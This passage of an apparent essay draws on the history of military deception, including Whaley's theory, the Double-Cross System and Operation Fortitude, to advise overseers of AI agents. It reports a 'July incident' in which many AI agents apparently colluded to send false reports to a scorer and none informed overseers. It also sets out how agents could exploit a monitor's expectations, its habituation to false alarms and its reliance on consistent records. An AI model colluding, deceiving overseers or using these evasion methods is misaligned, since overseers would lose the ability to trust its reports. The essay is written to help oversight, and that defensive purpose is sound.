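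The six methods are weaker on deception by letting things be. Chisholm and Feehan distinguish eight ways to deceive, which Monroe sets out in two groups of four. Let *p* be a false claim, such as "the software is safe". A deceiver can help to cause any of these four things:

- the target comes to believe *p*;
- the target goes on believing *p*;
- the target stops believing that *p* is false;
- the target never comes to believe that *p* is false.

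The deceiver can also merely allow any of the four to happen. Suppose one agent reports a false result and four other agents know it is false but say nothing, because the result suits them too. They have altered no record, and calling their silence masking would suggest that they did something to hide the truth. This matters a good deal when there are many agents, since one active deceiver may need only the silence of the rest.

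Rowe argues that the six classes are too coarse for computer systems. "Mimicking" covers an attacker who pretends to be a system administrator, a single decoy computer that imitates thousands of sites, and an error message that gives a false reason for a failure. The first falsifies who acted, the second what they acted on, and the third why something happened. A defender would have to check different facts in each case.

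Rowe's alternative comes from linguistics. A full description of an action fills a set of roles, called semantic cases, such as who did it, to what, with what instrument, where, when, for what purpose and with what effect. Rowe uses 32 of them. Rowe and Rothstein (2004) argue in *Two Taxonomies of Deception for Attacks on Information Systems*, an earlier version of the theory, that deception changes what the target thinks fills one or more of these roles. The Trojans thought the purpose of the horse was a peace offering, when it was an attack. They were also wrong about what came with the gift, since it contained soldiers, and about when the war ended.

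Each role gives an overseer a question that has a definite answer. If a transcript includes a claim that an agent ran a test, the overseer can ask whether that agent ran it, on which copy of the software, when, and with what result. Asking whether a deception is mimicking or inventing doesn't give the overseer anything as specific to check.

The scheme also has gaps. Rowe and Rothstein drop 11 of the 32 cases as irrelevant to attacks on computers, including the beneficiary, because they say the attacker always benefits. Rowe later restores the beneficiary to analyse fraudulent emails. An analysis of AI agents would need it too, because some of the July volunteers took risks for the sake of other agents' scores. Grant and Henderson also object that a later book-length version assumes the target is a computer system, which leaves out the people who use and defend it. That assumption fits the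 July agents' attempt to fool a scorer, but most oversight is done by a mix of people and programs.

Grant and Henderson compared seven theories of deception, including Whaley's and Rowe's, and found none that fully covers operations in both the physical world and computer networks. An overseer can use Whaley's planning sequence to help work out what a deceiver would want it to believe, and also use Rowe's roles to help decide which facts to check.

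### Dividing the work among many agents

Whaley's theory describes one planner deceiving one target. A ruse can combine several of the six methods, but the theory doesn't cover how several deceivers divide a ruse among themselves, which is the question that matters most for coordinated deception.

Gerwehr and Glenn point out that deceptions can add up when deceivers use several methods or repeat one at different times and places. Before attacking Israel in 1973, Egypt demobilised 20,000 troops, repeatedly rehearsed crossing the Suez Canal, spread rumours that made an attack seem unlikely and kept building defences as if its army meant to stay put. Each of these actions had an innocent explanation. An overseer who checks AI agents one at a time could likewise pass every one of them and miss a deception that lies in how their actions combine.

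Daniel and Herbig add a distinction between the people who approve a deception, those who plan it and those who carry it out. The people who carry it out may not know they are deceiving anyone. Daniel and Herbig cite a German general who reviewed wartime deception and considered it normal for deceivers to mislead their own troops to preserve secrecy. Similarly, one AI agent might invent a test result and another might honestly pass it on. The second agent's transcript would show no intent to mislead, because it had none, but its report would still help deceive the overseer.

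To describe a coordinated deception, then, one has to add at least four things to Whaley's account for each agent involved:

- which part of the story it hides or shows;
- how much of the plan it knows;
- where it got its part, and what keeps that part consistent with the others;
- how news of the target's reaction reaches it or whoever is planning.

The July incident included an example under each heading, from the organiser's assignments to the reports volunteers were supposed to send back. Most of this was visible in the messages between agents and would have been much harder to piece together from any single transcript.

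Human deceivers usually need such links, because people given separate parts of a false story will contradict one another unless someone coordinates them. AI agents that all read the plan from one file may need almost no such links, and an overseer would then have to look for the file.

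## How deceivers use what the target already believes

A deceiver who plans backwards from a goal works out what false belief the target must hold. The easiest choice is one the target already holds, because it is generally easier to maintain a belief than to produce evidence that changes it. The US Army's manual on battlefield deception lists this first among ten maxims and calls it "Magruder's principle", after a Confederate general. The Allies applied it in 1944 when they encouraged Hitler's expectation that they would land near Calais.

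### Why confirming is easier than persuading

Heuer, a former CIA officer, uses psychology experiments in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) to explain why deceivers build on what the target already believes. Bruner and Potter found that people who first saw a blurred image had more trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. In another experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers told participants at random that they were good or bad at this, and the participants kept believing their scores even after the researchers admitted making them up.

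Intelligence analysts often have to make an early judgement from vague reports. Later reports arrive one at a time, and each is small enough to fit that judgement, so nobody asks what they would all mean together. Once analysts have put their view in writing, they and their organisation also have a stake in it.

A false story that matches what the target expects gives the deceiver a large margin for error. Losing some signals hardly matters, because the target fills in the rest. Even a leak of the real plan may do little harm, since the target can explain it away. A deceiver who has to change the target's mind has no such margin, and the target's reluctance to abandon its beliefs then protects it.

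Heuer warns that laboratory findings may not carry over to real intelligence work, though the experienced analysts he taught thought these findings did. Applying them to a program extrapolates further. A scorer with fixed rules can't become attached to an earlier judgement, but a false report that meets its criteria won't trigger another check. A language-model monitor may be more like a human analyst. The model that read transcripts for the investigators of the July incident was often biased toward whichever agent it was reading about.

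### What the historical counts can support

The CIA's Office of Research and Development tried to test such ideas against history in an April 1980 paper, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*. The paper used Whaley's data on 232 military engagements between 1914 and 1973. The attacker used deception in 131 of them, and surprise followed in 123 of those. Of the 131 deceptions, 110 fitted what the target already believed.

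The table also includes an earlier version of the data, from *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), which allows a comparison with battles where nobody used deception.

| Data | Type of case | Cases | Target surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA paper, 1980 | Deception that fitted the target's beliefs | 110 | 106 (96%) |
| CIA paper, 1980 | Deception that did not fit them | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| *Stratagem*, 1969 | All deceptions | 84 | 74 (88%) |
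| *Stratagem*, 1969 | No deception | 83 | 30 (36%) |

In these figures, surprise is more than twice as common with deception as without it, and slightly more common still when the deception fits the target's beliefs. But the 36% for battles without deception means very little because of how Whaley chose them. His main lists include only battles that involved surprise or deception, so every battle there without deception was a surprise. He then added 53 battles that he knew had involved neither. If he had added 200, the figure would have been 13%. The cases without deception in the 1980 paper probably include many of the same battles, and if so they have the same weakness.

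Whaley also searched harder for deception in some cases than in others. Only six of his cases came to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to find deceptions, but it makes deception and surprise seem to occur together more often than they did.

Failed deceptions are probably missing from the record too. If the target never noticed the false signals, historians may have nothing to find, and Heuer points out that successful deceptions are more memorable. The CIA's comparison between deceptions that fitted the target's beliefs and those that didn't includes only eight failures, four in each group. If another 21 failures among the plans that fitted had gone unrecorded, the true success rate for those plans would be 81%, the same as for the plans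 that didn't fit. Failures in the other group may also have gone unrecorded, so it's hard to say whether the comparison overstates or understates the difference.

Finally, one scholar classified the cases, and others might have classified them differently. Whaley thought that the British fell completely for Hitler's "flimsy" pretence that he still meant to invade Britain, more than a year after he had dropped the idea. The US Army lists two German plans from that pretence, SHARK and HARPOON, among its examples of failed deceptions. SHARK was meant to suggest a landing by eight infantry divisions, but the Germans had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats for it. Judging what a target believed beforehand is even harder than judging whether a deception worked, especially for someone who already knows that the target was fooled.

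The statistics that Heuer, the CIA and the US Army present in support of Magruder's principle all come from Whaley, so they amount to one source rather than three. The psychological experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on him. Whaley's counts do show that deceivers have usually worked with the target's beliefs, but have sometimes succeeded without doing so. So an overseer shouldn't trust a report just because it was surprising.

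### How a target learns to stop noticing

A deceiver can also create the expectation it needs through conditioning. It repeats something until the target gets used to it, or changes something so gradually that the target never notices how much it has changed.

In early 1942 three large German warships were at Brest, in occupied France, and had to get home through the English Channel, past British radar. Jamming the radar only on the day they sailed would normally have alerted the British. General Wolfgang Martini, who ran the German air force's signals service, therefore had it jammed at the same time every day, until the British operators blamed the interference on atmospheric conditions. When the ships sailed through the Channel on 12 February, the jamming no longer alarmed anyone.

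The British used a similar trick in August 1943 to protect a raid on Peenemünde, where the Germans were developing rockets. For some time they had been sending Mosquitoes, fast light bombers, along the same route to attack Berlin. On the night of the raid, eight Mosquitoes flew that route again and drew 203 German fighters to Berlin, while 597 heavier bombers went to Peenemünde. The British lost 40 of those bombers and, according to one postwar German account, might have lost another 160 without the ruse.

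Conditioning can teach a target to respond to a sign, as well as to ignore one as the radar operators did. The German air defences had learned to respond, and the British needed their prompt response. An overseer can pick up habits of this kind too. For example, if it always restarts an agent whose tool has failed, an agent could come to rely on being restarted.

False alarms have much the same effect. Whaley counted 20 operations that followed at least one false alarm, and the target was surprised in 17 of them (85%). Without false alarms, the target was surprised in 85 of 143 operations (59%). These are the same selected battles, so the difference is only suggestive.

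A US Army manual gives more dramatic numbers from the CIA's research. Surprise followed in all 23 cases that combined deception with false alarms, but in only 67% of cases of deception without them. The 67% can't be right as the manual describes it, because removing the 23 cases from the 131 leaves 108 deceptions, of which 100, or 93%, achieved surprise. The 67% probably covers every operation without false alarms, including those without deception.

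Whaley's more useful finding is that many false alarms weren't tricks. At least a third of large military operations start late, usually because of weather or poor administration. In at least five of the 17 surprises that followed false alarms, some of the warnings had been correct when given, but the attacker then postponed the attack. Just before they sent the warning that mattered, several excellent spies lost credibility this way, including Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo.

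AI agents could wear down a monitor in the same way without meaning to. If honest agents keep setting off an alert through harmless mistakes, the people who run the monitor will eventually raise its threshold or stop reading that kind of alert. A dishonest agent then benefits from a blind spot it did not create.

### Why Stalin's warnings failed in 1941

The German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941, codenamed Barbarossa, is the main case in a dispute about how surprise works. One side of the dispute draws on a study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the American research institute RAND. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), her theory was that the Americans failed to see the signals (true signs of an attack) amid the noise (irrelevant and contradictory information).

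Whaley thought Wohlstetter's model was a dangerous way to think about deception, and wrote that any analyst who works by it "invites manipulation by deception planners". He developed his own explanation in a book about Barbarossa, which, according to *Book Reviews : Codeword Barbarossa*, argued that Hitler achieved surprise through a deliberate campaign to mask his intentions.

The two theories predict different effects from additional warnings. Suppose another ten German divisions arrive at the Soviet border. If noise is the problem, a report of them might get lost, but every further report makes the truth a little easier to see. In Whaley's account, the target sees the divisions but already has an explanation for them, such as the supposed exercise or the ultimatum that Stalin expected. More divisions then look like a bigger exercise or more pressure, so further reports can make the target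 more confident in the wrong explanation.

Events in Moscow fit Whaley's account better. According to HistoryNet's review of a later book by Murphy, the head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, dismissed warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation. He had therefore noticed the warnings, so they weren't lost in noise. Some of the information in circulation was also precise. In late May an informant told the head of the Associated Press's Berlin office that the Germans would invade at 3 a.m. on the fourth Sunday in June, which was the right day. That tip may not have reached Moscow.

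It is harder to show that the Germans achieved surprise because of their story. Stalin was already convinced that Hitler would deal with Britain first, and Murphy's account includes officials who withheld reports from Stalin or altered them to suit that conviction. The Germans might therefore have achieved surprise without any deception. The same difficulty arises when deceivers follow Magruder's principle, because the better a false story fits what the target already believes, the harder it is to tell afterwards how much the deceiver contributed.

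Golikov's case also shows that suspicion can help a deceiver. Heuer expects that analysts who become more alert to deception will dismiss evidence that doesn't fit their existing view. If the deceiver is supporting that view, the analysts will dismiss accurate evidence.

The theories lead an overseer to treat false information differently. Someone who thinks in terms of noise will want to filter it out. Whaley complained that intelligence services did this with camouflage. They worked hard to identify dummy tanks and guns, but only to correct their count of the real ones. He found no case in which they had mapped the dummies to see what the enemy wanted them to think. An overseer who finds false entries in several transcripts should study them together before correcting the record. If they all make the same part of the software look well tested, the overseer should examine that part.

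### The maxims from the target's side

The last part of the CIA paper turns its maxims for deceivers into advice for targets. The table does the same for overseers of AI agents, using the ten maxims as the US Army adopted them. Evidence from history or psychology supports some of the maxims, but others are anecdotal and largely untested, according to the manual.

| Advice to the deceiver | Question for the overseer |
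|---|---|
| Reinforce what the target already believes. | Which answer do we expect, and who knows that? |
| Use the target's habit of generalising from a few cases and missing gradual change. | How many cases is our trust based on, and what has changed since then? |
| Let false alarms come before the real event. | Which alerts do we now dismiss unread? |
| Control as many of the target's channels as possible. | Which of our sources could the agents not have altered? |
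| Choose between confusing the target and misleading it. | Who gains if we can't decide? |
| Save the best deceptions for high stakes. | Have we seen these agents when this much depended on the result? |
| Put off revealing actions until the last moment. | How late could we still stop the release? |
| Find out how the target is reacting. | What do agents learn from our verdicts? |
| Watch for unwanted side effects. | What else would this deception have changed? |
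| Make the target work for the false evidence. | Do we trust this more because we had to dig for it? |

A deception in North Africa in 1942 illustrates the last maxim. The British printed a false map that showed one route as hard going for vehicles, and left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. The Germans took the other route, which led straight to a strong British position. They probably found the map more convincing because they had obtained it by their own efforts. An overseer may likewise be more convinced by a reassuring file that it found by searching an agent's workspace, although the agent could have planted the file there.

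**What do we expect?** Suppose the company with the five agents has promised its customers the software by Friday. If one agent reports a serious flaw, engineers will probably go through its transcript line by line. They will read five reports that the software is safe much more quickly. A simple remedy is to write down, before opening the reports, which checks an unwelcome answer would get, then apply them to a welcome one too. Just telling people to be careful is unlikely to work. Heuer cites an experiment in which people kept making the same kind of biased estimate after researchers pointed out the bias and urged them to correct it. Whaley found calls for "constant alertness" useless as practical guidance.

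Expectations also come from an agent's record. Fifty honest reports on minor tasks may be weak evidence that the agent will report honestly on a task where it has much more to gain from a false report, since a deceiver has good reason to behave well until then.

The Allies knew what Hitler expected because they were reading his coded messages. An AI agent may only need to read its instructions to learn what its target expects, as the July agents did.

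Training can also teach an agent what its overseer wants to hear, without anyone telling it. A scorer rewards some reports and not others, and the rewarded kinds become more common. If the scorer tends to accept a confident summary without checking the test behind it, confident summaries will spread. Reports that conflict with the scorer's expectations earn nothing and disappear. After thousands of rounds, the agent's reports may closely match those expectations, so Magruder's principle can apply even though the agent never planned to deceive anyone. Five agents with the same training may also share the same picture of what their overseer wants to hear.

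Overseers can't keep all their expectations secret, because honest agents need to know what counts as good work. They can publish the standard but keep secret how they check work against it. Keeping some checks out of training would also help, because agents would never get feedback from them. Where agents write out their reasoning, overseers can search it for guesses about what the scorer or monitor checks for. These guesses may be wrong, as the July agents' were, but they still indicate which evidence the agents would have a reason to falsify.

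**What have we stopped noticing?** This is the hardest of the three questions to answer by reflection, but an overseer can test for it by reopening a random sample of dismissed alerts, or by slipping a few known examples of misconduct into the queue and seeing whether anyone catches them. Gradual change needs a different check. A monitor that flags activity that differs from last week's will miss a habit that grows a little every week, because last week's activity already contains most of it. Comparing today's transcripts with a fixed set from months ago would reveal the change, as long as the agents were behaving well when the overseer collected that set.

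## How intelligence services ran many false sources as one

Britain's deception of Germany in the Second World War was an unusually thorough application of the maxim that deceivers should control as many of the target's channels as possible. Britain took over the German spies on its territory and used them to deceive the service that had sent them. Each became a controlled source, meaning one that the target trusts but whose reports the deceiver decides. By 1944, dozens of these sources, many of them imaginary, were feeding the German army the same false story about where the Allies would land in France.

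J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that cleared the spies' reports, and he wrote an internal account in 1945. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, says that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". He limits the claim to the years between the fall of France in 1940, which cut off easy travel from the Continent, and the Allies' return in 1944. Germany also had five other sources of information about Britain: air reconnaissance, intercepted radio, prisoners, neutral embassies, and pre-war knowledge that it could update from newspapers. After the war the Allies searched German intelligence records for spies they had missed, and the book's foreword mentions no discovery that shook their confidence.

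### Turning a spy

Germany made its spies easier to catch by telling new ones whom to contact in an emergency. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, a paper for a US Air Force staff college, traces the system back to Arthur Owens, who offered to work for MI5, the British security service, in 1938. The Germans gave Owens a radio and sent later spies to him for help, and he handed them over to MI5. Germany sent 21 spies ahead of its planned invasion. Twenty surrendered or were caught, and the other killed himself. By 1941, according to HistoryNet, the British were regularly getting warning of new arrivals from decrypted German messages.

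MI5 had to put a captured spy on the air quickly, because the Germans would want an explanation for a silence of several weeks. But it also needed the spy's whole life story, since any part might come up in a German question. The spy might also be hiding a warning signal, such as an agreed word that meant he was under arrest. MI5 often sent one message, changing the dating and word order in case either contained a signal, and then faked a radio breakdown while it kept questioning him.

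Each spy had a case officer, who ideally handled nobody else and tried to see everything as the spy would. A single parachutist might also need a radio operator, two guards, an officer with a car and a housekeeper. The Germans helped pay for this by sending their spies about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945.

Masterman wanted a turned spy to live a real spy's life as far as possible. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the spy or a substitute went there and looked at them as cautiously as a real spy would. Masterman illustrates the risk of inventing details with a man who claims to have escaped through France. When an interrogator asks about the ferry at a certain river, the man describes it well, but there was only a bridge. Case officers also recorded everything a spy had said, done or claimed to have done. The file on Owens grew to 35 volumes, and Masterman thought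 that files of this size had become hard to use.

### Paying for trust with the truth

A turned spy was of little use for deception until the Germans trusted him, which took months or years of mostly true reports. From January 1941 until May 1945 the Twenty Committee, named after the double cross in the Roman numeral XX, met every week to decide which truths to give away. No message could go to Germany without written approval. If the Germans asked a spy with training in aeronautics about a certain aircraft, ignoring the question would ruin his credibility, but a full answer might do more harm than his work could ever make up for. The committee had to weigh these risks, and MI5 could not do that alone because it didn't know enough about aircraft.

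The committee also compared the spies' reports with each other. Two spies who disagreed on an easily checked fact would both lose credibility, but Masterman adds that reports "must not bear too close a resemblance to one another". The British were therefore managing how much their sources agreed. An overseer can't treat small differences between five AI agents' reports as proof that the agents worked separately.

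MI5 judged whether the Germans believed a spy by studying the questions they asked him, the money they sent and what they said when he met them in neutral countries. It could also read many of their coded messages. In what Tavares calls a "closed loop", the British sent a false report, saw how far it travelled and what the Germans made of it, then changed whatever had failed to convince. The questions also gave clues to German plans. When the Germans stopped asking about beach defences, they had presumably given up the idea of invading.

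### Garbo and the spies who did not exist

Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom MI5 codenamed Garbo, began deceiving the Germans on his own. MI5's *Agent GARBO* tells how he approached the British three times in 1941 without success. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to London, but went to Lisbon instead. There he used a guidebook and a few reference works to write reports from "Britain", where he had never been. One report described men in Glasgow who "would do anything for a litre of wine", and the Germans apparently saw nothing odd in it. According to Tavares, Garbo wrote 39 reports in nine months. One described an imaginary convoy from Liverpool to Malta, which German submarines prepared to intercept.

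The British brought Garbo to London in April 1942. There he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. The two men wrote 315 letters to the Germans, averaging 2,000 words each. According to the official history of British intelligence, as cited by MI5, the Germans in Spain had so much material from Garbo that they stopped trying to get other spies into Britain.

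Imaginary spies had practical advantages over real ones. They couldn't confess, demand money for themselves or change sides. If a report turned out to be false, Garbo could blame an imaginary sub-agent and drop him. When an imaginary spy became a liability, MI5 could give him a fatal illness or stage his arrest. Masterman says that by the later stages of the war, some of those involved preferred imaginary spies to real ones for deception.

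The Germans once asked for a report on the Isle of Wight, which a real spy could hardly have entered. MI5 invented a detailed story of a sub-agent slipping onto the island. Harris admitted in his summary of the case that the story read like a spy novel, but the Germans believed it and thought more highly of the sub-agent afterwards.

Garbo also sent reports that were true but came too late. In November 1942, one of his sub-agents saw a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage, on its way to the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter reporting this was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived after them. The Germans apologised for the delay and called his reports "magnificent".

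Overseers of AI agents can also mistake separate names for separate sources. The agents on the German wiki used 3,700 names, but there were not necessarily 3,700 agents. Unlike German intelligence, an overseer who runs the agents can match each name to a run that took place. Any name without a matching run needs an explanation.

### The invented army of 1944

By the spring of 1944, the Allies could no longer hide that they would land somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. English Heritage says a secret group of officers, the London Controlling Section, had been working on a deception plan since July 1943. One part, Fortitude South, aimed to make the Germans expect the attack later and farther east than it would come, near Calais. After the Normandy landings, it was meant to persuade them that a bigger attack on Calais was still coming.

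That required the Germans to believe that a large army was still waiting in England. The Allies invented the First US Army Group, supposedly in Kent and Essex under General Patton. MI5 says it consisted of 11 non-existent divisions with 150,000 men. Masterman describes a mix of a real American army, which belonged to the group until it left for France, and an invented British one, which stayed behind. When the real units reached France, the Germans could learn from prisoners that the spies had described those units correctly, which gave the Germans more reason to believe in the invented divisions.

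The Germans had little use for gossip from Cabinet ministers. Their staff officers wanted facts, such as which division had moved where, and preferred to draw their own conclusions. The British therefore gave different spies different facts to report:

- Garbo's network and Brutus, a Polish officer with access to military information, supplied most of the false list of units.
- Tate, supposedly a farm worker, went to help on a farm in Kent and "met" a railway clerk there, who gave him the timetable for moving the invented army to its ports.
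- Treasure spent her weekends in Bristol and reported hardly any troop movements in the southwest.
- Mullet, who worked in insurance, reported that the government had asked his company for its records on industry around Calais.

None of these facts would have persuaded the Germans by itself. Treasure reported only an absence of troops, which mattered because the others had reported troops in the southeast.

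The Allies also had to give the Germans evidence of the army from sources other than spies. Caddell lists dummy tanks, aircraft and landing craft, as well as false radio messages between units. He notes that dummy tanks need camouflage, because tanks left in the open would look suspicious, but the camouflage has to be poor enough for the enemy to see through. *Fortitude South* adds that the Allies bombed the Calais region more heavily than Normandy. Deception aircraft also avoided key radar stations, because the Germans needed those stations to detect the aircraft. In 1943 the British dropped an earlier plan to invent seven to ten divisions because they couldn't spare enough people to imitate the divisions' radio traffic.

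On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo sent a long message, supposedly after conferring with all his sub-agents. He wrote that there had been 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the landings, when the real number was about 50. He argued that Normandy had to be a diversion because none of Patton's divisions had joined the fighting. Two days later Berlin described all the past week's reports from his network as confirmed "without exception". The Germans moved one armoured division to the Somme and another to Ghent, both closer to Calais, and cancelled the orders of an infantry division that had probably been about to leave for Normandy.

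According to Masterman, about seven offensive divisions that the Allies expected to meet in Normandy stayed near Calais for a fortnight. MI5 says the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there through July and August. The figures cover different periods and different kinds of division, so both could be right.

It's less clear how much the message contributed. On the day Garbo sent it, General Rommel told the German army in Normandy that the High Command expected a big landing farther up the coast. The Japanese military attaché in Berlin reported the same expectation that day, and Hitler had expected Calais from the start. The message therefore probably confirmed what the Germans already believed. There is better evidence that the spies influenced German estimates of Allied forces. The Allies captured a German map of the position on 15 May that included the invented units and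 relied largely on Garbo and Brutus. Bowen, reviewing *Bodyguard of Lies*, Anthony Cave Brown's popular history of the deception, thinks that more people would have died in the landings without the deception but that calling it decisive may be an exaggeration.

### What German analysts could have noticed

The Germans had several chances to discover the deception. No German had met most of Garbo's network. His reports on small matters were often accurate, but his best warnings arrived too late to use. The spies had predicted invasions of Norway that never came. As summer went on, the prisoners the Germans took in France came from the real units the spies had described but never from the invented ones.

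Each of these facts had an innocent explanation. Spies' letters are often slow, armies change their plans, and Patton's divisions could have been missing from Normandy because they were waiting to attack Calais. Masterman expected the Germans to stop trusting every spy who reported a false threat to Norway, but they usually didn't. They thought the Allies had dropped the plan or had fooled an honest spy with dummy landing craft.

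To reject these explanations, the Germans needed sources that the British didn't control, and they had few. Their air force could do only limited reconnaissance over Britain. A man in Portugal codenamed Ostro sent reports that MI5 hadn't written. He said they came from spies in Britain, but he was making them up. The Twenty Committee worried that he might guess the right landing place. If he had, German analysts would have had a correct report from an invented source and false ones from sources they trusted, with no good way to tell which to believe.

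Any officer in the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, could recruit a spy, and the officer's prestige and probably income then depended on that spy's reputation. When Berlin doubted a report, the spy's handler usually defended it. Handlers also passed reports up without examining them closely. They sometimes didn't say which spy a report came from, so their superiors couldn't compare one spy's reports over time.

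MI5 once tested this trust unintentionally. It deliberately ran one spy badly so that the Germans would see he was under British control and the other spies would look genuine by comparison. The mistakes were crude and obvious, but the Germans went on trusting him.

The case of Bronx, another of the controlled spies, suggests that the Germans were not checking whether their spies' reports had proved true. In May 1944 she sent her bank in Lisbon a telegram asking for £50 for her dentist. In a code agreed with the Germans, this meant that she had definite news of a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. No such landing took place, but in March 1945 the Germans sent her a new version of the code and asked her to warn them of the next invasion.

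An overseer can avoid some of these mistakes by tracking the accuracy of each agent's important reports separately from that of its many minor ones. Somebody other than the team that built or chose an agent should also judge its reliability. Masterman admits that his own case officers became too attached to their spies, so even services better organised than the Abwehr can have this problem.

According to HistoryNet, the plan required Hitler to believe that the invasion force was about twice its real size. A well-known story offers one reason the Germans overestimated the Allied forces. Colonel von Roenne, who was responsible for the German estimates, supposedly found out that the SS intelligence service was halving his figures before passing them on. He began doubling them to compensate, and then the SS stopped halving them. Bowen takes the story from Cave Brown's book, which he says has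 many errors of detail, and adds "if true". The captured map shows that the invented divisions had entered German records whether or not the story is true. The story still describes a real danger for anyone who adjusts reports for an expected bias, since the people who write the reports may already be compensating for that adjustment.

### The Trust and the Cuban spies

A participant exposed another large deception, known as the Trust. The Soviet secret police set it up in the early 1920s as a false underground organisation of monarchists. It told Russian exiles and several foreign intelligence services that the Soviet regime was already weakening from within and that they should leave the resistance to the Trust. Some of its members were genuine monarchists who didn't know who was running it. In 1925, it lured Sidney Reilly, who had spied for Britain, across the Finnish border to his death.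 Two years later, Eduard Opperput, one of its leading figures, fled to Finland and exposed it.

The Cuban case went on much longer. In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer stationed in Czechoslovakia, defected to the United States. He revealed that nearly all the spies the CIA thought it had in Cuba, several dozen people, were working for the Cuban government. The CIA had recruited them separately over many years and apparently never established that they were under common control.

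The British feared exposure for a similar reason, although the danger came from Germans who wanted to help them. An Abwehr officer who changed sides would naturally tell the British about every German spy he knew in Britain, and the Germans would then expect the British to arrest those spies. If Garbo and the others went on reporting as usual, the Germans would realise that the British controlled them. This nearly happened in May 1944, when the Germans seized an officer in Lisbon, codenamed Artist, who was secretly helping the British and knew enough to expose several of their best double agents. MI5 had to close one important group of double-agent cases, and D-Day came before the Germans had fully uncovered the affair.

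The spies themselves were also a danger to the deception. Treasure had a signal she could have used to warn the Germans that she was under British control. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* says that she never sent it and that MI5 retired her after the landings.

A deception that nobody exposes may never enter the record, so the Trust and Cuba don't show that somebody always talks. The Double-Cross System survived the war without a fatal leak, and the public got Masterman's account of it only in 1972, with the British government's permission. When defectors did come forward, it was often years too late to help the people who had relied on the false sources.

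### What AI agents can do without

These operations shared at least four needs. The table lists the traces each need is likely to leave, and what changes when the deceivers are AI agents that run on the same model and can copy text freely.

| Need | Likely traces | For AI agents that share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Central direction | Orders, approvals, and reports that change theme together | Weaker: a shared file or shared habits can replace many of the orders |
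| Consistent records | Notes of past claims that participants consult before they answer | Much weaker inside the story; unchanged where the story meets outside facts |
| Feedback | Questions about how the target decides, and changes soon after its verdicts | Remains, unless the agents already know what the target accepts |
| Silence | Warnings to keep quiet, and doubts or refusals among participants | Uncertain: depends on how the agents are disposed to act |

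Central direction mattered to the British partly because their services had conflicting interests. A naval officer might want to use up a spy's credibility to save one ship, while MI5 wanted to keep him for the invasion. Copies of one model may have fewer such conflicts, but they still need a way to change their story together when events make it outdated. The July agents did hand out tasks in writing, which left hundreds of assignments for investigators to find.

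Keeping a false story consistent has become much easier. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, points out in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article about human spies, that few people have the skill to keep up a false persona for long, and that language models reduce the skill required. A model can take in a spy's past reports and write new ones that are consistent with them. AI agents could do the same with each other's reports, without needing fifty volumes of files or a case officer to remember what each of them had said.

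Copying text leaves a different trace, and Masterman tried to avoid it by keeping reports from looking too similar. But honest agents running on the same model also write alike, so shared wording is weaker evidence of contact than a shared detail that only one agent could have discovered.

Sharing a model doesn't give agents the outside evidence their story needs. Patton's fictitious army needed radio traffic and tanks visible from the air, which better letters from Garbo could not have supplied. Similarly, five agents that report a test they never ran have to explain why the output files are missing and the computing time went unused. They can falsify some of these records if they have access to them, so an overseer should keep at least some where the agents can't write to them.

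The July agents were also much less careful than MI5. Masterman kept his spies ignorant of each other wherever he could, so that if one was exposed, the others would not be. The agents put nearly everything on one message board, so whoever found it could identify most of the participants. More cautious agents might communicate less, but that would make it harder for them to divide the work or correct mistakes.

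### Whether an AI agent would report the others

Human participants have talked out of fear, conscience or hope of a better future. Masterman says Artist disliked Nazism, thought Germany had lost, and wanted to protect his business interests after the war. A conspiracy with many human members is fragile because their motives differ and any one of them can expose it.

Numbers may give much less protection with AI agents. If each agent has an independent chance *p* of alerting a human, the chance that at least one of *n* agents will do so is

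1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were 1%, the chance that none of 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the July message board, would raise an alert would be about six in a million. Yet no agent alerted anyone, although a few thought of it. Either each agent's chance of reporting was far below 1%, or the agents were not independent. Both are plausible. Copies of one model in similar circumstances tend to make the same choice, and agents that read each other's messages can talk each other out of their doubts. When all the agents share the same reluctance, adding another thousand hardly raises the chance of an alert.

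The July incident is only one case, and other models might behave differently. Overseers could train agents to report misconduct, give them an easy way to do so, and then stage a plot to see how often they report it. Agents that recognise the staging might report only then, so overseers would need to treat a good result with some caution. Adding an agent built on a different model could also help, if it doesn't share the others' reluctance to report and they don't leave it out of their plans.

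An overseer would still need to check an agent's report, because the agent might have mistaken open cooperation for collusion or have something to gain by accusing the others. The overseer can check more easily than the services that questioned defectors could, because it can look up the messages and runs that the agent names. It should do this before it confronts anyone, since the other agents may destroy evidence once they know that one of them has reported them. But if no agent reports anything, the overseer has learned very little, and it should plan its other checks as if no agent ever will.

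## Testing whether agreeing reports are independent

When no agent informs on the others, an overseer has to judge the reports themselves. If five agents report that a piece of software is safe, how strongly their agreement supports that claim depends mostly on how likely they would all be to report the same thing if the software were unsafe.

### What five matching reports are worth

If each agent is right 80% of the time, it is four times as likely to report "safe" when the software is safe (80%) as when it isn't (20%). This gives each report a likelihood ratio of 4. An overseer who is certain that the agents worked independently can multiply these ratios, so five "safe" reports favour "safe" by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the overseer initially thought the software was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, they should now be 99.9% sure it is safe.

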